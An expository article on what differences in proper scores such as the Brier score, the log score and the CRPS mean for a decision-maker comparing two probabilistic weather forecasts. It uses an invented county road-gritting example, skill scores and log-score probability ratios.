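# What a difference in proper scores tells a decision-maker about two probabilistic forecasts

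## Probabilistic forecasts, proper scores and the score difference

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability to every possible outcome, such as a 70% chance of frost tonight and a 30% chance of none. A scoring rule, or score, is a formula that turns the forecast and the actual outcome into a number. A score is proper if forecasters can expect their best result by stating the probabilities they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces proper scores to meteorology, and they have since spread to economics, psychology, machine learning and online forecasting tournaments. People mostly use them to find out which of two forecasters or models is better. It is much less clear what the size of the difference between two scores should mean to someone acting on the forecasts.

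Suppose the manager of a county's roads decides each winter evening whether to send out the gritting lorries. A free public service supplies a probability of frost, and a private firm sells its own. The firm shows that its mean score over the same 100 nights last winter was 0.145, against 0.166 for the free service, where lower is better. (These figures are invented, as are the others about the roads below.) The manager can tell from the scores that the firm did better, but not whether the difference of 0.021 is worth the fee.

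### Scoring one night

Write f for the forecast probability of frost and X for the outcome, with X = 1 if frost comes and X = 0 if it does not. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared gap between them:

Brier score = (f − X)²

The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened:

log score = −log₂ f if frost comes, −log₂(1 − f) if it does not

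With logarithms to base 2, the score is in bits, and meteorologists often call it ignorance. The statistician I. J. Good proposed it in 1952. *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) reports that he also wanted the UK Met Office's budget to rise and fall with the office's score.

Suppose that one evening the firm gives frost a probability of 0.6 and the free service gives it 0.8. If frost comes, the firm's Brier score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and the free service's is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. The log scores are −log₂ 0.6 = 0.74 bits and −log₂ 0.8 = 0.32 bits. The free service wins that night under both formulas. If the night stays mild, the firm wins, and by more:

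| | Frost | No frost |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, firm (0.6) | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Brier score, free service (0.8) | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Firm minus free service | +0.12 | −0.28 |
| Log score in bits, firm | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| Log score in bits, free service | 0.32 | 2.32 |
| Firm minus free service | +0.42 | −1.00 |

The two formulas give very different results when an extreme forecast is wrong. If a forecaster gives frost a probability of 0 and frost occurs, the Brier score is 1, the worst possible, and the log score is infinite.

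For a quantity that can take any numerical value, such as temperature, the usual score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It is the Brier score of the forecast probability that the outcome is at or below x, integrated over all x.

### What makes a score proper

Let q be the probability that frost will come. A forecast f then has a Brier score of (1 − f)² with probability q and f² with probability 1 − q, so its expected score is

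q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = f² − 2qf + q = (f − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term, q(1 − q), does not depend on the forecast. The first term is zero when f = q and positive for any other f. If q is 0.7, the expected score is 0.21 for a forecast of 0.7 and 0.25 for a forecast of either 0.5 or 0.9.

A score is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the distribution from which the outcome comes. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. The calculation above shows that the Brier score is strictly proper. So is the log score: there the expected cost of giving f when the probability is q is

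q log₂(q/f) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − f)),

a quantity known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero at f = q and positive everywhere else.

Many reasonable-looking formulas are improper. Bröcker and Smith discuss one, the naive linear score, which is minus the probability given to what happened. With q = 0.7, an honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of −(0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = −0.58. A forecast of 1 has an expected score of −0.70, which is better because lower scores are better. A forecaster graded this way does best by forecasting frost with certainty whenever it is more likely than not. The road manager should therefore first ask the firm which formula it used, because under an improper score the less accurate service can get the better average score, however many nights are compared.

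Propriety does not fix the units of a score. Waghmare and Ziegel note that multiplying a scoring rule by a positive constant, or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, does not change which forecast minimises its expected value. For example, *The theory of proper scoring rules*, in the documentation of the software package scoringrules, gives a formula for several categories that adds the squared errors for "frost" and "no frost", which yields exactly twice the Brier score defined here. Under that version, the firm's lead would be 0.042 instead of 0.021. Some authors also reverse the sign so that higher is better. The manager learns very little from "0.021" without knowing the convention, which itself establishes only the units.

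### The mean score and the score difference

One night provides little evidence, as the table shows. A forecaster's mean score is the sum of its scores over N cases, divided by N. The score difference is the mean score of the first forecast minus the mean score of the second. With the firm's forecast first, the difference is 0.145 − 0.166 = −0.021. A negative difference means that the first forecast did better.

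Both forecasts have to face the same cases, and the formula for the expected Brier score shows why. If the firm gives f₁ and the free service f₂ on the same night, the expected difference in their scores is

(f₁ − q)² − (f₂ − q)².

The term q(1 − q), which measures how unpredictable the night was, cancels when both forecasts are for the same night but not when the nights differ. Where frost comes on half of all nights, somebody who forecasts 0.5 every evening will have an average score of 0.25. Where it comes on one night in ten, a constant forecast of 0.1 will average 0.09. Neither forecaster knows anything beyond the local frequency, yet their averages differ by 0.16, more than seven times the firm's lead. Rescaling each score by its local baseline does not solve the problem, because it also rescales the penalties for error. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) concludes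 that there is no fair way to compare scores from different sets of events.

Gaps in the record can cause the same problem, for instance if a service issues no forecast on difficult evenings. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, compared several sets of temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City and kept only the 590 days for which every basic forecast and the observation were available.

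### The missing true probability

The q in these formulas is an aid to reasoning, and the road manager will never observe it. The manager can see whether frost occurred, but not what its probability had been. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, adds that in weather forecasting the same underlying distribution never recurs in the life of a forecast system, so repetition cannot reveal it either. In expectation, the formula supports something like the claim that the firm's forecasts were "closer to the truth by 0.021", but "the truth" here is q, which nobody can know.

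Propriety does not require a true probability. Bröcker and Smith let q stand for a forecaster's own probability. The inequality then means that forecasters who calculate expected scores from their own probabilities will never expect a rival's forecast to score better than theirs. This is a consistency requirement on the scoring formula and assumes nothing about the world.

A user does have a record of frequencies. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses. Meteorologists also call this reliability. Suppose the free service used only two probabilities all winter. It gave frost a 10% chance on 60 nights, and frost came on 6 of them, which is 10%. It gave frost an 80% chance on the other 40 nights, and frost came on 24 of them, which is only 60%.

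MacKay sets out the standard way to split a mean Brier score when forecasts fall into groups like these. With the sign turned so that lower is better, it reads

mean Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability term.

Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the overall frequency of the event. Frost came on 30 nights in 100, so uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Resolution is the average squared gap between the frequency in each group and b, here 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.3)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.06. The better the forecasts separate frosty nights from mild ones, the larger it is. The last term is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the frequency that followed, here 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.016, and it grows as calibration gets worse. The free service's score is therefore 0.21 − 0.06 + 0.016 = 0.166.

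The manager could remove that 0.016 by reading "0.8" as "0.6". The free service's score would fall to 0.150, cutting the firm's lead from 0.021 to 0.005, assuming the firm's forecasts had no calibration error of their own to remove. The correction would probably work a little less well next winter, since it is based on last winter's nights. Even so, in this example a user who kept a record of forecasts and outcomes could get most of the firm's advantage without buying its forecasts.

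### Quality and value

All of this concerns how well forecasts match outcomes. In *What is a good forecast?* (1993), the meteorologist Allan Murphy argued that this is only one of three things people mean when they call a forecast good. Consistency is the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgement. Quality is the match between forecasts and observations. Value is the extra benefit, economic or otherwise, that decision-makers get from using the forecasts.

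Proper scores encourage consistency, the first of these, because a forecaster who wants a low score has no reason to shade a probability up or down. Outsiders can rarely check whether a forecaster has shaded a probability, and Brooks and Doswell set consistency aside because they had no access to anybody's judgements. In a passage that Brown quotes in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, Murphy called failing to express uncertainty "an extreme form of inconsistency" and said it generally does the greatest possible harm to quality and value as well.

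A mean score is designed to measure quality. Bröcker and Smith say that the true value of a forecast is its utility to the end user, but that scores should ideally provide a general measure of quality "independent of any specific end user". Such a score cannot include what an ungritted road costs one county. A forecast can therefore have high quality but little value, or the reverse. The meteorologists' website *Forecast verification* gives the example of clear skies forecast over the Sahara in the dry season, which will be right nearly every time and help almost nobody. In its opposite example, a model predicts scattered thunderstorms in a region but puts them in the wrong spots. Most standard measures would rate that forecast as poor, but a forecaster writing the public bulletin might still find it very useful.

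The Oklahoma City forecasts were single temperatures without probabilities, so their CRPS is just the absolute error. The human forecasters missed the day's high by 2.80°F on average. The best automated guidance, an average of two statistical forecasts, missed by 3.04°F, so the human forecasters improved on it by 0.24°F, or about 8%. They also made only 8 errors above 10°F in the 590 days, compared with 12 for the guidance. Brooks and Doswell treat the value of that improvement as an open question because they had not studied the people who used the forecasts. They assumed that a few degrees make no difference to many users most of the time, but they allowed for exceptions. One was a traveller when rain is on the way and the temperature is near freezing. Another was a power company predicting demand, for which a small improvement can save tens of thousands of dollars.

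In a later paper, *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services*, Doswell and Brooks conclude from this that the relation between quality and value is so complex that theory can do little more than show where the complexity comes from, and that forecasters will have to measure value by working with their users. That may be right about estimating the dollar value of a national weather service, but it is too pessimistic for a manager with one decision to make and a rough idea of the costs.

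When a score is hard to interpret, the common remedy is to quote a percentage. Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026) write in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* that the magnitude of an average score usually has no interpretation, and they turn to skill scores, which express the improvement relative to a benchmark. They suggest that a 10% improvement over a simple benchmark might persuade somebody to adopt a new method, while 1% might not be worth the effort, "depending on the application". For the road manager, the firm's score is 13% lower than the free service's. Measured from a reference forecast of 0.3 every night, which would have scored 0.21, the free service covers 21% of the distance to a perfect score and the firm covers 31%. The firm's brochure could therefore present the same 0.021 difference as a 13% improvement or as a rise in skill from 21% to 31%. Both versions remove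 the arbitrary units, but neither takes account of the price of salt or the cost of an accident, so whether the improvement is worth the effort still depends largely on the application.

Du points out that the difference between two scores ranks the forecasts, and so gives a preference, but leaves open "how much better one is in a meaningful way" unless it also has an interpretation that relates to the user's benefit. Du thinks the log score has such an interpretation, in terms of the probability each forecast gave to what happened, but that the CRPS and several other proper scores do not. Du is also wary of interpretations based on a particular scenario, such as a gambler betting on the forecasts, because anyone who can describe the scenario that exactly could write down their own gains and losses and use those instead of the score. The road manager might well be able to do this, but a weather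 service choosing one model for thousands of users would not know their gains and losses, and would have to learn what it can from the score difference.

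## What a ranking by a proper score leaves out

People who compare forecasts often publish little more than a ranking, such as the firm first and the free service second. If both forecasts cost the same, the road manager may need nothing else. But the firm charges a fee, and the manager cannot tell from a ranking whether the firm's lead is large enough to justify it. The firm would still have come first with a mean score of 0.1450 against 0.1451, a lead 210 times smaller than its actual one.

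A count of nights won is even less informative. Suppose the true probability of frost is 0.25 every night. One forecaster says 0.25, which is the best possible forecast, and another always says 0.05. The second forecaster scores better on every mild night, because 0.05 is closer to what happened, and so wins about three nights in four. But the first has the better mean score. Under the Brier score, it wins by 0.34 on a frosty night and loses by only 0.06 on a mild one. A firm that advertises how often it beat its rivals leaves out the size of each win and loss, so readers can't tell from the count which forecast is better.

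### How two proper scores can pick different winners

A strictly proper score ranks the true probability first, but strict propriety does not determine the order of the other forecasts, and in practice every forecast differs from the true probability. *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory* (Roulston and Smith, 2002) gives an example in which the true probability of an event is 0.25. Model A forecasts 0.05 and model B forecasts 0.475, so A is too low by 0.2 and B is too high by 0.225.

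Under the Brier score, the expected cost of an error is its square. That comes to 0.2² = 0.0400 for A and 0.225² = 0.0506 for B, so A is better. The expected log scores are

A: −0.25 log₂ 0.05 − 0.75 log₂ 0.95 = 1.080 + 0.056 = 1.136 bits

B: −0.25 log₂ 0.475 − 0.75 log₂ 0.525 = 0.269 + 0.697 = 0.966 bits

and B is better. These are expected values, free of sampling noise, so more data would not bring the two scores into agreement.

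The Brier penalty is symmetric. It depends only on the distance between the forecast and the true probability, so a forecast of 0.45 would do exactly as well as A's 0.05. The log penalty is not symmetric: 0.45 has an expected log score of 0.935 bits, far better than A's 1.136. A derivative in Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, shows where the asymmetry comes from. As a forecast f moves away from the true probability q, its expected log score worsens at a rate proportional to

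|f − q| / (f(1 − f)).

For the Brier score, the rate is 2|f − q|. The log score's rate has an extra divisor, f(1 − f), which is 0.2475 at a forecast of 0.45 and 0.0475 at 0.05. With the same error of 0.2, the log penalty therefore rises about five times as fast at 0.05 as at 0.45, and it goes to infinity as the forecast approaches zero.

If the event is frost, the same result appears night by night:

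| | Frost (1 night in 4) | No frost (3 nights in 4) | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, A (0.05) | 0.903 | 0.003 | 0.2275 |
| Brier score, B (0.475) | 0.276 | 0.226 | 0.2381 |
| A minus B | +0.627 | −0.223 | −0.0106 |
| Log score in bits, A | 4.32 | 0.07 | 1.136 |
| Log score in bits, B | 1.07 | 0.93 | 0.966 |
| A minus B | +3.25 | −0.86 | +0.170 |

Under both scores, A loses on frosty nights and gains on mild ones. Mild nights are three times as common, so A comes out ahead if its loss on a frosty night is less than three times its gain on a mild one. The loss is 2.8 times the gain under the Brier score and 3.8 times the gain under the log score, so A comes out ahead only under the Brier score.

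These ratios also show that the two scores disagree about A and B only over a fairly narrow range of true probabilities. The Brier score puts A ahead whenever the true probability is below 0.2625, the midpoint of the two forecasts, while the log score puts A ahead only below about 0.21. Roulston and Smith's true probability of 0.25 lies between these two thresholds. The range widens as one of the forecasts gets closer to 0 or 1. For forecasts of 0.01 and 0.5, it runs from 0.15 to 0.255.

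Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, cite the statistician Leonard Savage's 1971 result that, for a yes/no event, squared distance is the only symmetric penalty a proper score can produce, up to a change of scale. Every other proper score treats some errors of equal size differently depending on their direction. Whether that is a fault depends on how the forecast is used. A gives frost too little probability and B gives it too much. Some users would lose more from A's error and others from B's, so a symmetric penalty is not neutral.

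Machete compares how three proper scores rank two forecasts that miss the true probability by the same amount on opposite sides, when the error is smaller than the probability of the less likely outcome. The log score ranks the less certain forecast higher, meaning the one nearer to 50%. The Brier score ranks them equal, and the spherical score ranks the more confident one higher. The spherical score is minus the probability given to what happened, divided by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities, so lower is better. With a true probability of 0.25, forecasts of 0.05 and 0.45 have expected spherical scores of −0.762 and −0.739, so 0.05 ranks higher.

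Machete also shows when the Brier and log scores must agree. If two forecasts err on the same side of the true probability, the closer one wins under both. If they err on opposite sides, the closer one can lose under the log score, but only if the two errors are near enough in size and the closer forecast is more confident. A forecast between 0.025 and about 0.09 beats B's 0.475 under the Brier score but loses to it under the log score. A forecast from about 0.09 up to the true probability of 0.25 beats it under both.

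### When every proper score gives the same order

The road manager might hope that the problem goes away once both services are calibrated. It does not. Suppose two new services cover the same 100 nights, with frost on 30 of them, and neither has any calibration error:

| | Service with road sensors | Service with satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| Lower forecast | 20% on 80 nights, frost on 16 | 0% on 25 nights, frost on none |
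| Higher forecast | 70% on 20 nights, frost on 14 | 40% on 75 nights, frost on 30 |
| Mean Brier score | 0.170 | 0.180 |
| Mean log score, bits | 0.754 | 0.728 |

The sensor service has the better Brier score, and the satellite service has the better log score. Each provides information that the other lacks. The sensors identify a group of nights on which frost is likely, while the satellite images identify a group on which it is impossible. The log score gives more credit for correct certainty, and the Brier score gives more credit here for separating the likely nights from the rest.

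Patton (2014), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, proves that all proper scores rank two forecasts in the same order when three conditions hold together. One forecaster must have all the information that the other has, and some more that matters. Any models they use must be correct, and must also be free of estimation error, the error that comes from fitting a model to limited data.

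If the better-informed forecaster uses its information correctly, its forecast is the true distribution given everything that either forecaster knows. Under any proper score, no other forecast can then have a better expected score on that night. Averaging over nights preserves this order. *Optimal probabilistic forecasts* (2020) describes a related case in which the models are correct and the information is equivalent. Forecasts tuned to different proper scores then perform equally well under all of those scores, apart from sampling variation.

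Patton shows that if any of the three conditions fails, the ranking may depend on which proper score is used. The sensor and satellite services don't meet the first condition, since neither has all of the other's information, and A and B don't meet the second. Patton concludes that at least one condition will be in doubt in almost all practical applications, which seems right for weather services that run different models on different data.

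In one of Patton's simulations, the choice of score changed which of two forecasts ranked higher, even though both used the same data. The simulation generated 10,000 days of stock returns in which large losses were more common than large gains. One forecast used a bell curve, which was the wrong shape, and estimated its spread from the previous 100 days. The other used the previous 100 returns themselves as the distribution, which gave it a more flexible shape but more estimation error. Patton scored both with versions of the CRPS that put more or less weight on different parts of the range. The bell curve scored better with equal weights, but the order reversed when the weights emphasized losses enough. An investor worried about large losses and one who cares equally about the whole range could therefore reasonably choose different forecasts.

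It is less clear how often proper scores rank real forecasts differently. Machete cites Bickel (2007), who found that the Brier, log and spherical scores ranked competing forecasts differently, and Boero and colleagues (2011), who found that several scores ranked two sets of UK inflation forecasts similarly. Hu and Kash (2025), in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, describe a wider test by Merkle and Steyvers, in which some proper scores gave very similar rankings and others gave obviously different ones.

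Both patterns appear in Patton's data on forecasts of US inflation. These forecasts give a single number rather than probabilities, but a similar theory applies. Forecasting the mean minimizes the expected value of many different penalties, just as forecasting the true distribution gives the best expected score under many scoring rules. Over 136 quarters from 1982 to 2016, the consensus of professional forecasters was slightly more accurate than that of ordinary consumers under squared error, but less accurate under some of the other penalties. The ranking of one pair of individual professionals also depended on the penalty, while another pair kept the same order under every penalty Patton tried.

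With more than two possible outcomes, proper scores can also differ in which parts of a forecast they use. Douven, in *Scoring in Context*, imagines an election between Ashley, Bertrand and Charlotte, which Charlotte wins. Three colleagues each gave Charlotte a probability of 0.4. David put 0.1 on Ashley and 0.5 on Bertrand, Emma put 0.5 on Ashley and 0.1 on Bertrand, and Frank put 0.3 on each. The log score uses only the probability of what happened, so all three tie. The Brier score, averaged over the three candidates, gives Frank a better score, 0.18 against 0.21 for the other two, because it also depends on how a forecaster spreads the remaining probability.

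Douven reports that specialists disagree about which treatment is right. Bickel favours the log score because it always gives a better score to a higher probability on the truth. Selten favours the Brier score, partly because he thinks the log score reacts too strongly to small differences in some situations and too weakly in others. Douven thinks the answer depends on context. If the three outcomes were exam grades A, B and C, and the student got a C, David would seem to have done best because he put most of the remaining probability on the nearest grade, but neither score depends on how close the grades are to each other.

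Waghmare and Ziegel accept that proper scores will rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and they see no alternative. They advise choosing a score that suits the application. Patton advises naming one score in advance, so that forecasters can tune their models to it. He also warns against averaging a forecaster's performance over several measures, because the average can hide a real advantage on the measure that matters. For the road manager, a firm that leads under both the Brier and the log score has a stronger case than one that leads under a score it chose afterwards, though it may not lead under every other proper score. Du gives a case in which the log score and the CRPS rank two forecasts of a quantity, one too wide and one too narrow, in opposite orders.

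### The units of a score difference

Suppose the manager settles on the Brier score. Because rescaling or shifting a proper score leaves it proper, the firm could still report last winter's results in any of these forms:

| Convention | Firm | Free service | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error for "frost" | 0.145 | 0.166 | 0.021 |
| Summed over "frost" and "no frost" | 0.290 | 0.332 | 0.042 |
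| Probabilities written as percentages | 1,450 | 1,660 | 210 |
| Score minus that of a constant 0.3 forecast | −0.065 | −0.044 | 0.021 |

A gap of 0.01 in a brochure could therefore be half the size it seems, if the firm summed over both outcomes. The difference between conventions grows with the number of outcomes. Roulston and Smith, like Machete and Douven, divide the sum by the number of outcomes. For two outcomes this gives the squared error used here, but for three it gives a third of the summed version, so David's score of 0.21 in the election would be 0.62 if summed. The log score is similarly ambiguous, because B's lead of 0.170 over A becomes 0.118 with natural logarithms instead of base 2. Du notes that the choice of base never affects a ranking. Readers therefore can't tell from a ranking that the base has changed.

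In the last row of the table, the gap is unchanged but the individual scores are now negative, so it no longer makes sense to say that the firm's score is 13% lower. A percentage calculated directly from two scores depends on where zero is on the scale.

Ratios of gaps are safer, and they show the relative size of improvements, which a ranking does not. The firm leads the free service by 0.021, and the free service leads the constant forecast of 0.3, which scored 0.21, by 0.044. The firm's improvement over the free service is thus about 48% of the free service's improvement over the constant forecast. This ratio is the same under every convention in the table, because any multiplier cancels and any added amount drops out of both gaps.

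How much worse one forecast is than another depends on which proper score is used. If the true probability is 0.25, a forecast of 0.15 has an expected Brier score 0.01 above the minimum, and a forecast of 0.05 has one 0.04 above it, which is 4 times as large. Under the log score, the excesses are 0.049 and 0.325 bits, a ratio of about 6.7. Both scores rank the 0.15 forecast as better, but no fixed multiplier converts a Brier gap into a log-score gap.

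### Skill scores and the choice of reference

Skill scores remove the arbitrary units, because any multiplier cancels in the ratio:

skill = (reference score − forecast score) / (reference score − perfect score)

A perfect forecast scores 0 on the Brier score and on the log score of an event, so for these the skill score is 1 − forecast score / reference score. This ratio has no unit, but it depends on the reference forecast, which the report's author can choose.

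Take two forecasts with Brier scores of 0.08 and 0.09:

| Reference score | Skill of the 0.08 forecast | Skill of the 0.09 forecast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 68% | 64% | 4 points |
| 0.10 | 20% | 10% | 10 points |

Both references could be used for the same set of nights. A constant forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, and a constant forecast of 11% would score about 0.10 if frost came on about 11% of nights. The two forecasts being compared look excellent and almost equal against the 50% reference. Against the 11% reference they look modest, and the seller of the better one can call it twice as skilful as its rival, although the gap between their scores is still 0.01. The difference between two skill scores is that gap divided by the reference score, so it is no easier to compare with a fee than the gap itself.

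Gneiting and Raftery describe the normal choice of reference as the long-run distribution of the quantity at that place and time of year. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle how to combine places. Hamill and Juras warn in *Measuring forecast skill* that skill scores can mislead when the frequency of the event varies across the sample. Suppose a county has hill roads with frost on 80% of nights and an equal number of coast roads with frost on 20%. A forecaster who knows only those two frequencies and uses them as forecasts scores 0.16 on both kinds of road. Frost has a frequency of 50% over the whole county, which gives a reference score of 0.25, so the forecaster appears to have a skill of 36%, even though the skill is zero when measured against each road's own frequency.

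The other end of the scale, the perfect forecast, is also a problem because forecasters usually cannot reach it, as Wheatcroft (2019) points out in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*. Weather observations contain errors and the atmosphere magnifies them, so even a perfect model could at best give correct probabilities. If the true probability of frost is 0.25 every night, a forecaster who says so has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Against a reference score of 0.25, that is a skill of 25%, the best anyone could expect. A manager would be wrong to conclude that three-quarters of the possible improvement remained. Wheatcroft notes that one could instead divide by the improvement available to the best probabilistic forecast, but that forecast's score is never known in practice.

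Gneiting and Raftery add that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. The reason is that the reference's score usually depends on the outcome, so the forecaster's penalty gets a different divisor depending on what happens. An extreme version calculates a skill score for each night separately. If the reference forecast is 0.3, its Brier score is 0.49 when frost comes and 0.09 when it does not. A forecaster who believes that the probability is 0.5 will then try to minimise

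0.5 × (1 − f)²/0.49 + 0.5 × f²/0.09.

The smaller divisor makes errors on mild nights count more than five times as much. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.5 therefore maximizes expected skill by reporting f = 0.16. This dishonest forecast has an expected skill of +14%, compared with −64% for the honest one.

The distortion shrinks quickly if the forecaster averages both scores over many nights before dividing, because a single outcome then hardly moves the divisor. With 100 nights, the best answer in this example is about 0.495. Gneiting and Raftery cite Murphy's 1973 proof that the benefit of such hedging becomes negligible for the Brier skill score as the number of independent forecasts grows. The distortion disappears if the divisor is fixed before the season starts, since dividing by a constant only changes the units. The loss of propriety is therefore a minor worry for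 a full winter of forecasts, but a serious one for short records or for averages of nightly skill scores.

Short records also bias the skill score in favour of the reference. Wheatcroft shows this for single-number forecasts from two systems whose independent errors have the same typical size. Neither system is better, so the skill of one measured against the other should be zero, but its expected value over N cases is 1 − N/(N − 2), which is −25% for 10 cases and −2% for 100. The bias arises because the skill score divides by the reference's score, which exaggerates the reference's lead when it happens to do well and shrinks the other system's lead when the reference does badly. Wheatcroft found the same kind of bias in simulations with the Brier and log scores, but none in the plain score difference.

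Wheatcroft objects more broadly that the percentage can remove a meaning the original score had. If one forecast misses the temperature by 3 degrees on average and another by 4, a skill score of 25% is easy to understand, because the typical miss is a quarter smaller. If the mean *squared* errors are 3 and 4, the skill score is again 25%, but the typical miss, measured by the square root, is only 13% smaller. More meaning is lost with the log score. We can learn something about the probabilities that two forecasts gave to what happened from a difference in bits, but not from a percentage alone. A log skill score of 10% could be a gain of 0.02 bits over a reference that scored 0.2, or 0.2 bits over one that scored 2.

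Wheatcroft therefore recommends reporting the raw scores, which is good advice so long as the report also gives the formula. The road manager can work out the skill scores from the two mean scores and the reference's score on the same nights, but cannot recover the gap from a brochure that prints only the percentages.

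## A log score difference as a ratio of probabilities

The difference between two forecasts' log scores, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. For example, the firm gave frost a probability of 0.6 one evening, and the free service gave it 0.8. If the night stays mild, the firm gave the actual outcome 0.4 and the free service gave it 0.2. The firm's probability is twice as large, so its score is better by 1 bit. If frost comes, the ratio is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and the firm's score is 0.42 bits worse because log₂ 0.75 ≈ −0.42.

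The same arithmetic works for a whole winter. Let p₁, p₂, … be the probabilities that the first forecast gave to what happened on each night, and r₁, r₂, … those that the second gave. Subtracting one logarithm from another gives the logarithm of a ratio, so over N nights

lead of the first forecast = (1/N) × [log₂(p₁/r₁) + log₂(p₂/r₂) + … + log₂(p_N/r_N)].

The lead is the score difference with its sign reversed, since lower scores are better. Raising 2 to the power of the lead turns it back into a ratio:

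| Lead in bits | Ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.007 |
| 0.08 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 |

The free service's mean log score last winter was 0.73 bits. Suppose the firm's was 0.65. The firm's lead of 0.08 bits then means that it gave about 6% more probability to what happened. The ratio is also the same whatever the base of the logarithm. Model B's lead over model A was 0.170 in base 2 and 0.118 with natural logarithms, but 2 to the power of 0.170 and e to the power of 0.118 are both 1.125.

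The road manager can do this calculation from the two recorded forecasts and the recorded outcome, without knowing the true probability of frost. Du regards this as the log score's main advantage in interpretation, because the simplest reading of a Brier score difference depends on that unknown probability.

### Bits as the length of a message

Roulston and Smith explain the unit by imagining two people who hold the same forecast. One of them learns the outcome and sends it to the other in a code of 0s and 1s. To keep their messages short on average, they agreed beforehand to give short codes to likely outcomes and long codes to unlikely ones. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that the best code for an outcome with probability p is −log₂ p bits long, which is the log score.

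Two forecasts for the same night, with four possible outcomes, would lead to these codes:

| Outcome | First forecast | Its code | Second forecast | Its code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No frost | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 00 |
| Light frost | 1/4 | 10 | 1/4 | 01 |
| Hard frost | 1/8 | 110 | 1/4 | 10 |
| Snow | 1/8 | 111 | 1/4 | 11 |

The first forecast's code is one bit shorter than the second's if there is no frost and one bit longer if it snows. When the probabilities are not powers of a half, the ideal length is not a whole number of bits, but a code for many nights together can come very close to it per night.

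The mean log score is therefore the average number of bits per night that the recipient still needs in order to learn what happened. Learning last winter's 100 outcomes would take about 100 bits for someone with no information, 88 for someone who forecast 0.3 every night, 73 for a user of the free service and 65 for a customer of the firm.

Roulston and Smith applied the score to nearly two years of forecasts for Heathrow airport, starting in February 1999. Each forecast gave the probabilities that the day's temperature would be above or below average for the time of year. Without a forecast, each outcome has a probability of about 50% and the score is 1 bit. Forecasts built from 51 weather simulations scored about 0.63 bits up to three days ahead, but 1 bit at nine days, where they no longer added any information. The improvement of 0.37 bits multiplies the probability by 1.29, so the forecasts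 typically assigned about 65% instead of 50% to the outcome that occurred.

The bit has a definite meaning as a unit of message length, but message length matters to few users of weather forecasts. The ratio of probabilities contains the same information and is easier for the road manager to understand.

### What "twice the probability on average" means

Du writes that a 1-bit lead means the better forecast gives the outcome twice the probability "on average". *Assessing the Significance of Model Selection in Ecology* (Wheatcroft, 2020) similarly describes a 3-bit lead as 2³ times more probability density on average. Both statements are right only if the average is a geometric mean, the Nth root of the product of the N probability ratios. Most readers will think of the arithmetic mean, which can be very different.

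Suppose two forecasters give equal probabilities to what happened on nine events out of ten. On the tenth, one gave it 51.2% and the other 0.05%, a ratio of 1,024. The base-2 logarithms of the ten ratios are nine zeros and a 10, so the mean lead is 1 bit and the geometric mean ratio is 2, although the ratio was not 2 on any event. The ordinary average of the ratios is 103.3, and the median is 1. A forecaster who gave twice the probability every time would also have a mean lead of 1 bit.

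The geometric mean is still the right average to use. If the ratio is 4 on one night and 1/4 on the next, the ordinary average is 2.125, which seems to favour the first forecaster. Inverting both ratios gives 2.125 again, which now seems to favour the second. The geometric mean is 1 either way.

Comparing ordinary averages of the probabilities would be worse, because that amounts to using the naive linear score, which rewards forecasters for claiming more certainty than they have.

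A seller who quotes a lead in bits should therefore also show how the ratios vary from case to case. The manager could tell from just the median ratio and the few largest ones whether the advantage is spread across most nights or comes from a handful.

### Ten-year forecasts of global temperature

Climate researchers have used the ratio to judge whether a computationally demanding simulation forecasts better than a simple statistical rule. They tested HadCM3, a climate model from the UK Met Office, on hindcasts (forecasts for past dates whose outcomes are known) of global mean temperature. The Met Office had started ten simulations in every year from 1960 to 2009 and run each for ten years. The simulations were generally too cool, so the researchers corrected for this before turning each set of ten into a probability distribution.

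The rule, called Dynamic Climatology, starts from the observed temperature in the launch year. To forecast three years ahead, for example, it adds to that temperature, one at a time, each three-year change in the historical record except those around the period it is forecasting. The resulting spread of temperatures is the forecast.

A temperature can take any value, so these forecasts give a probability density, the probability per degree near each value. The ratio works in the same way. The probability of a very narrow interval is roughly its width times the density, and the width cancels when one forecast is divided by the other. (The ratio also survives a change of variable, such as from wind speed to wind power.)

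One year ahead, HadCM3 gave the outcome about 70% more probability than Dynamic Climatology did, a lead of about 0.77 bits. At longer ranges its lead was just over half a bit, or about 41% more probability. These figures are much easier to discuss than a difference in CRPS, which the researchers knew no intuitive way to interpret. They also found that averaging temperatures over five years made the forecasts look more accurate, because the averages vary less, but hardly changed how the two methods compared.

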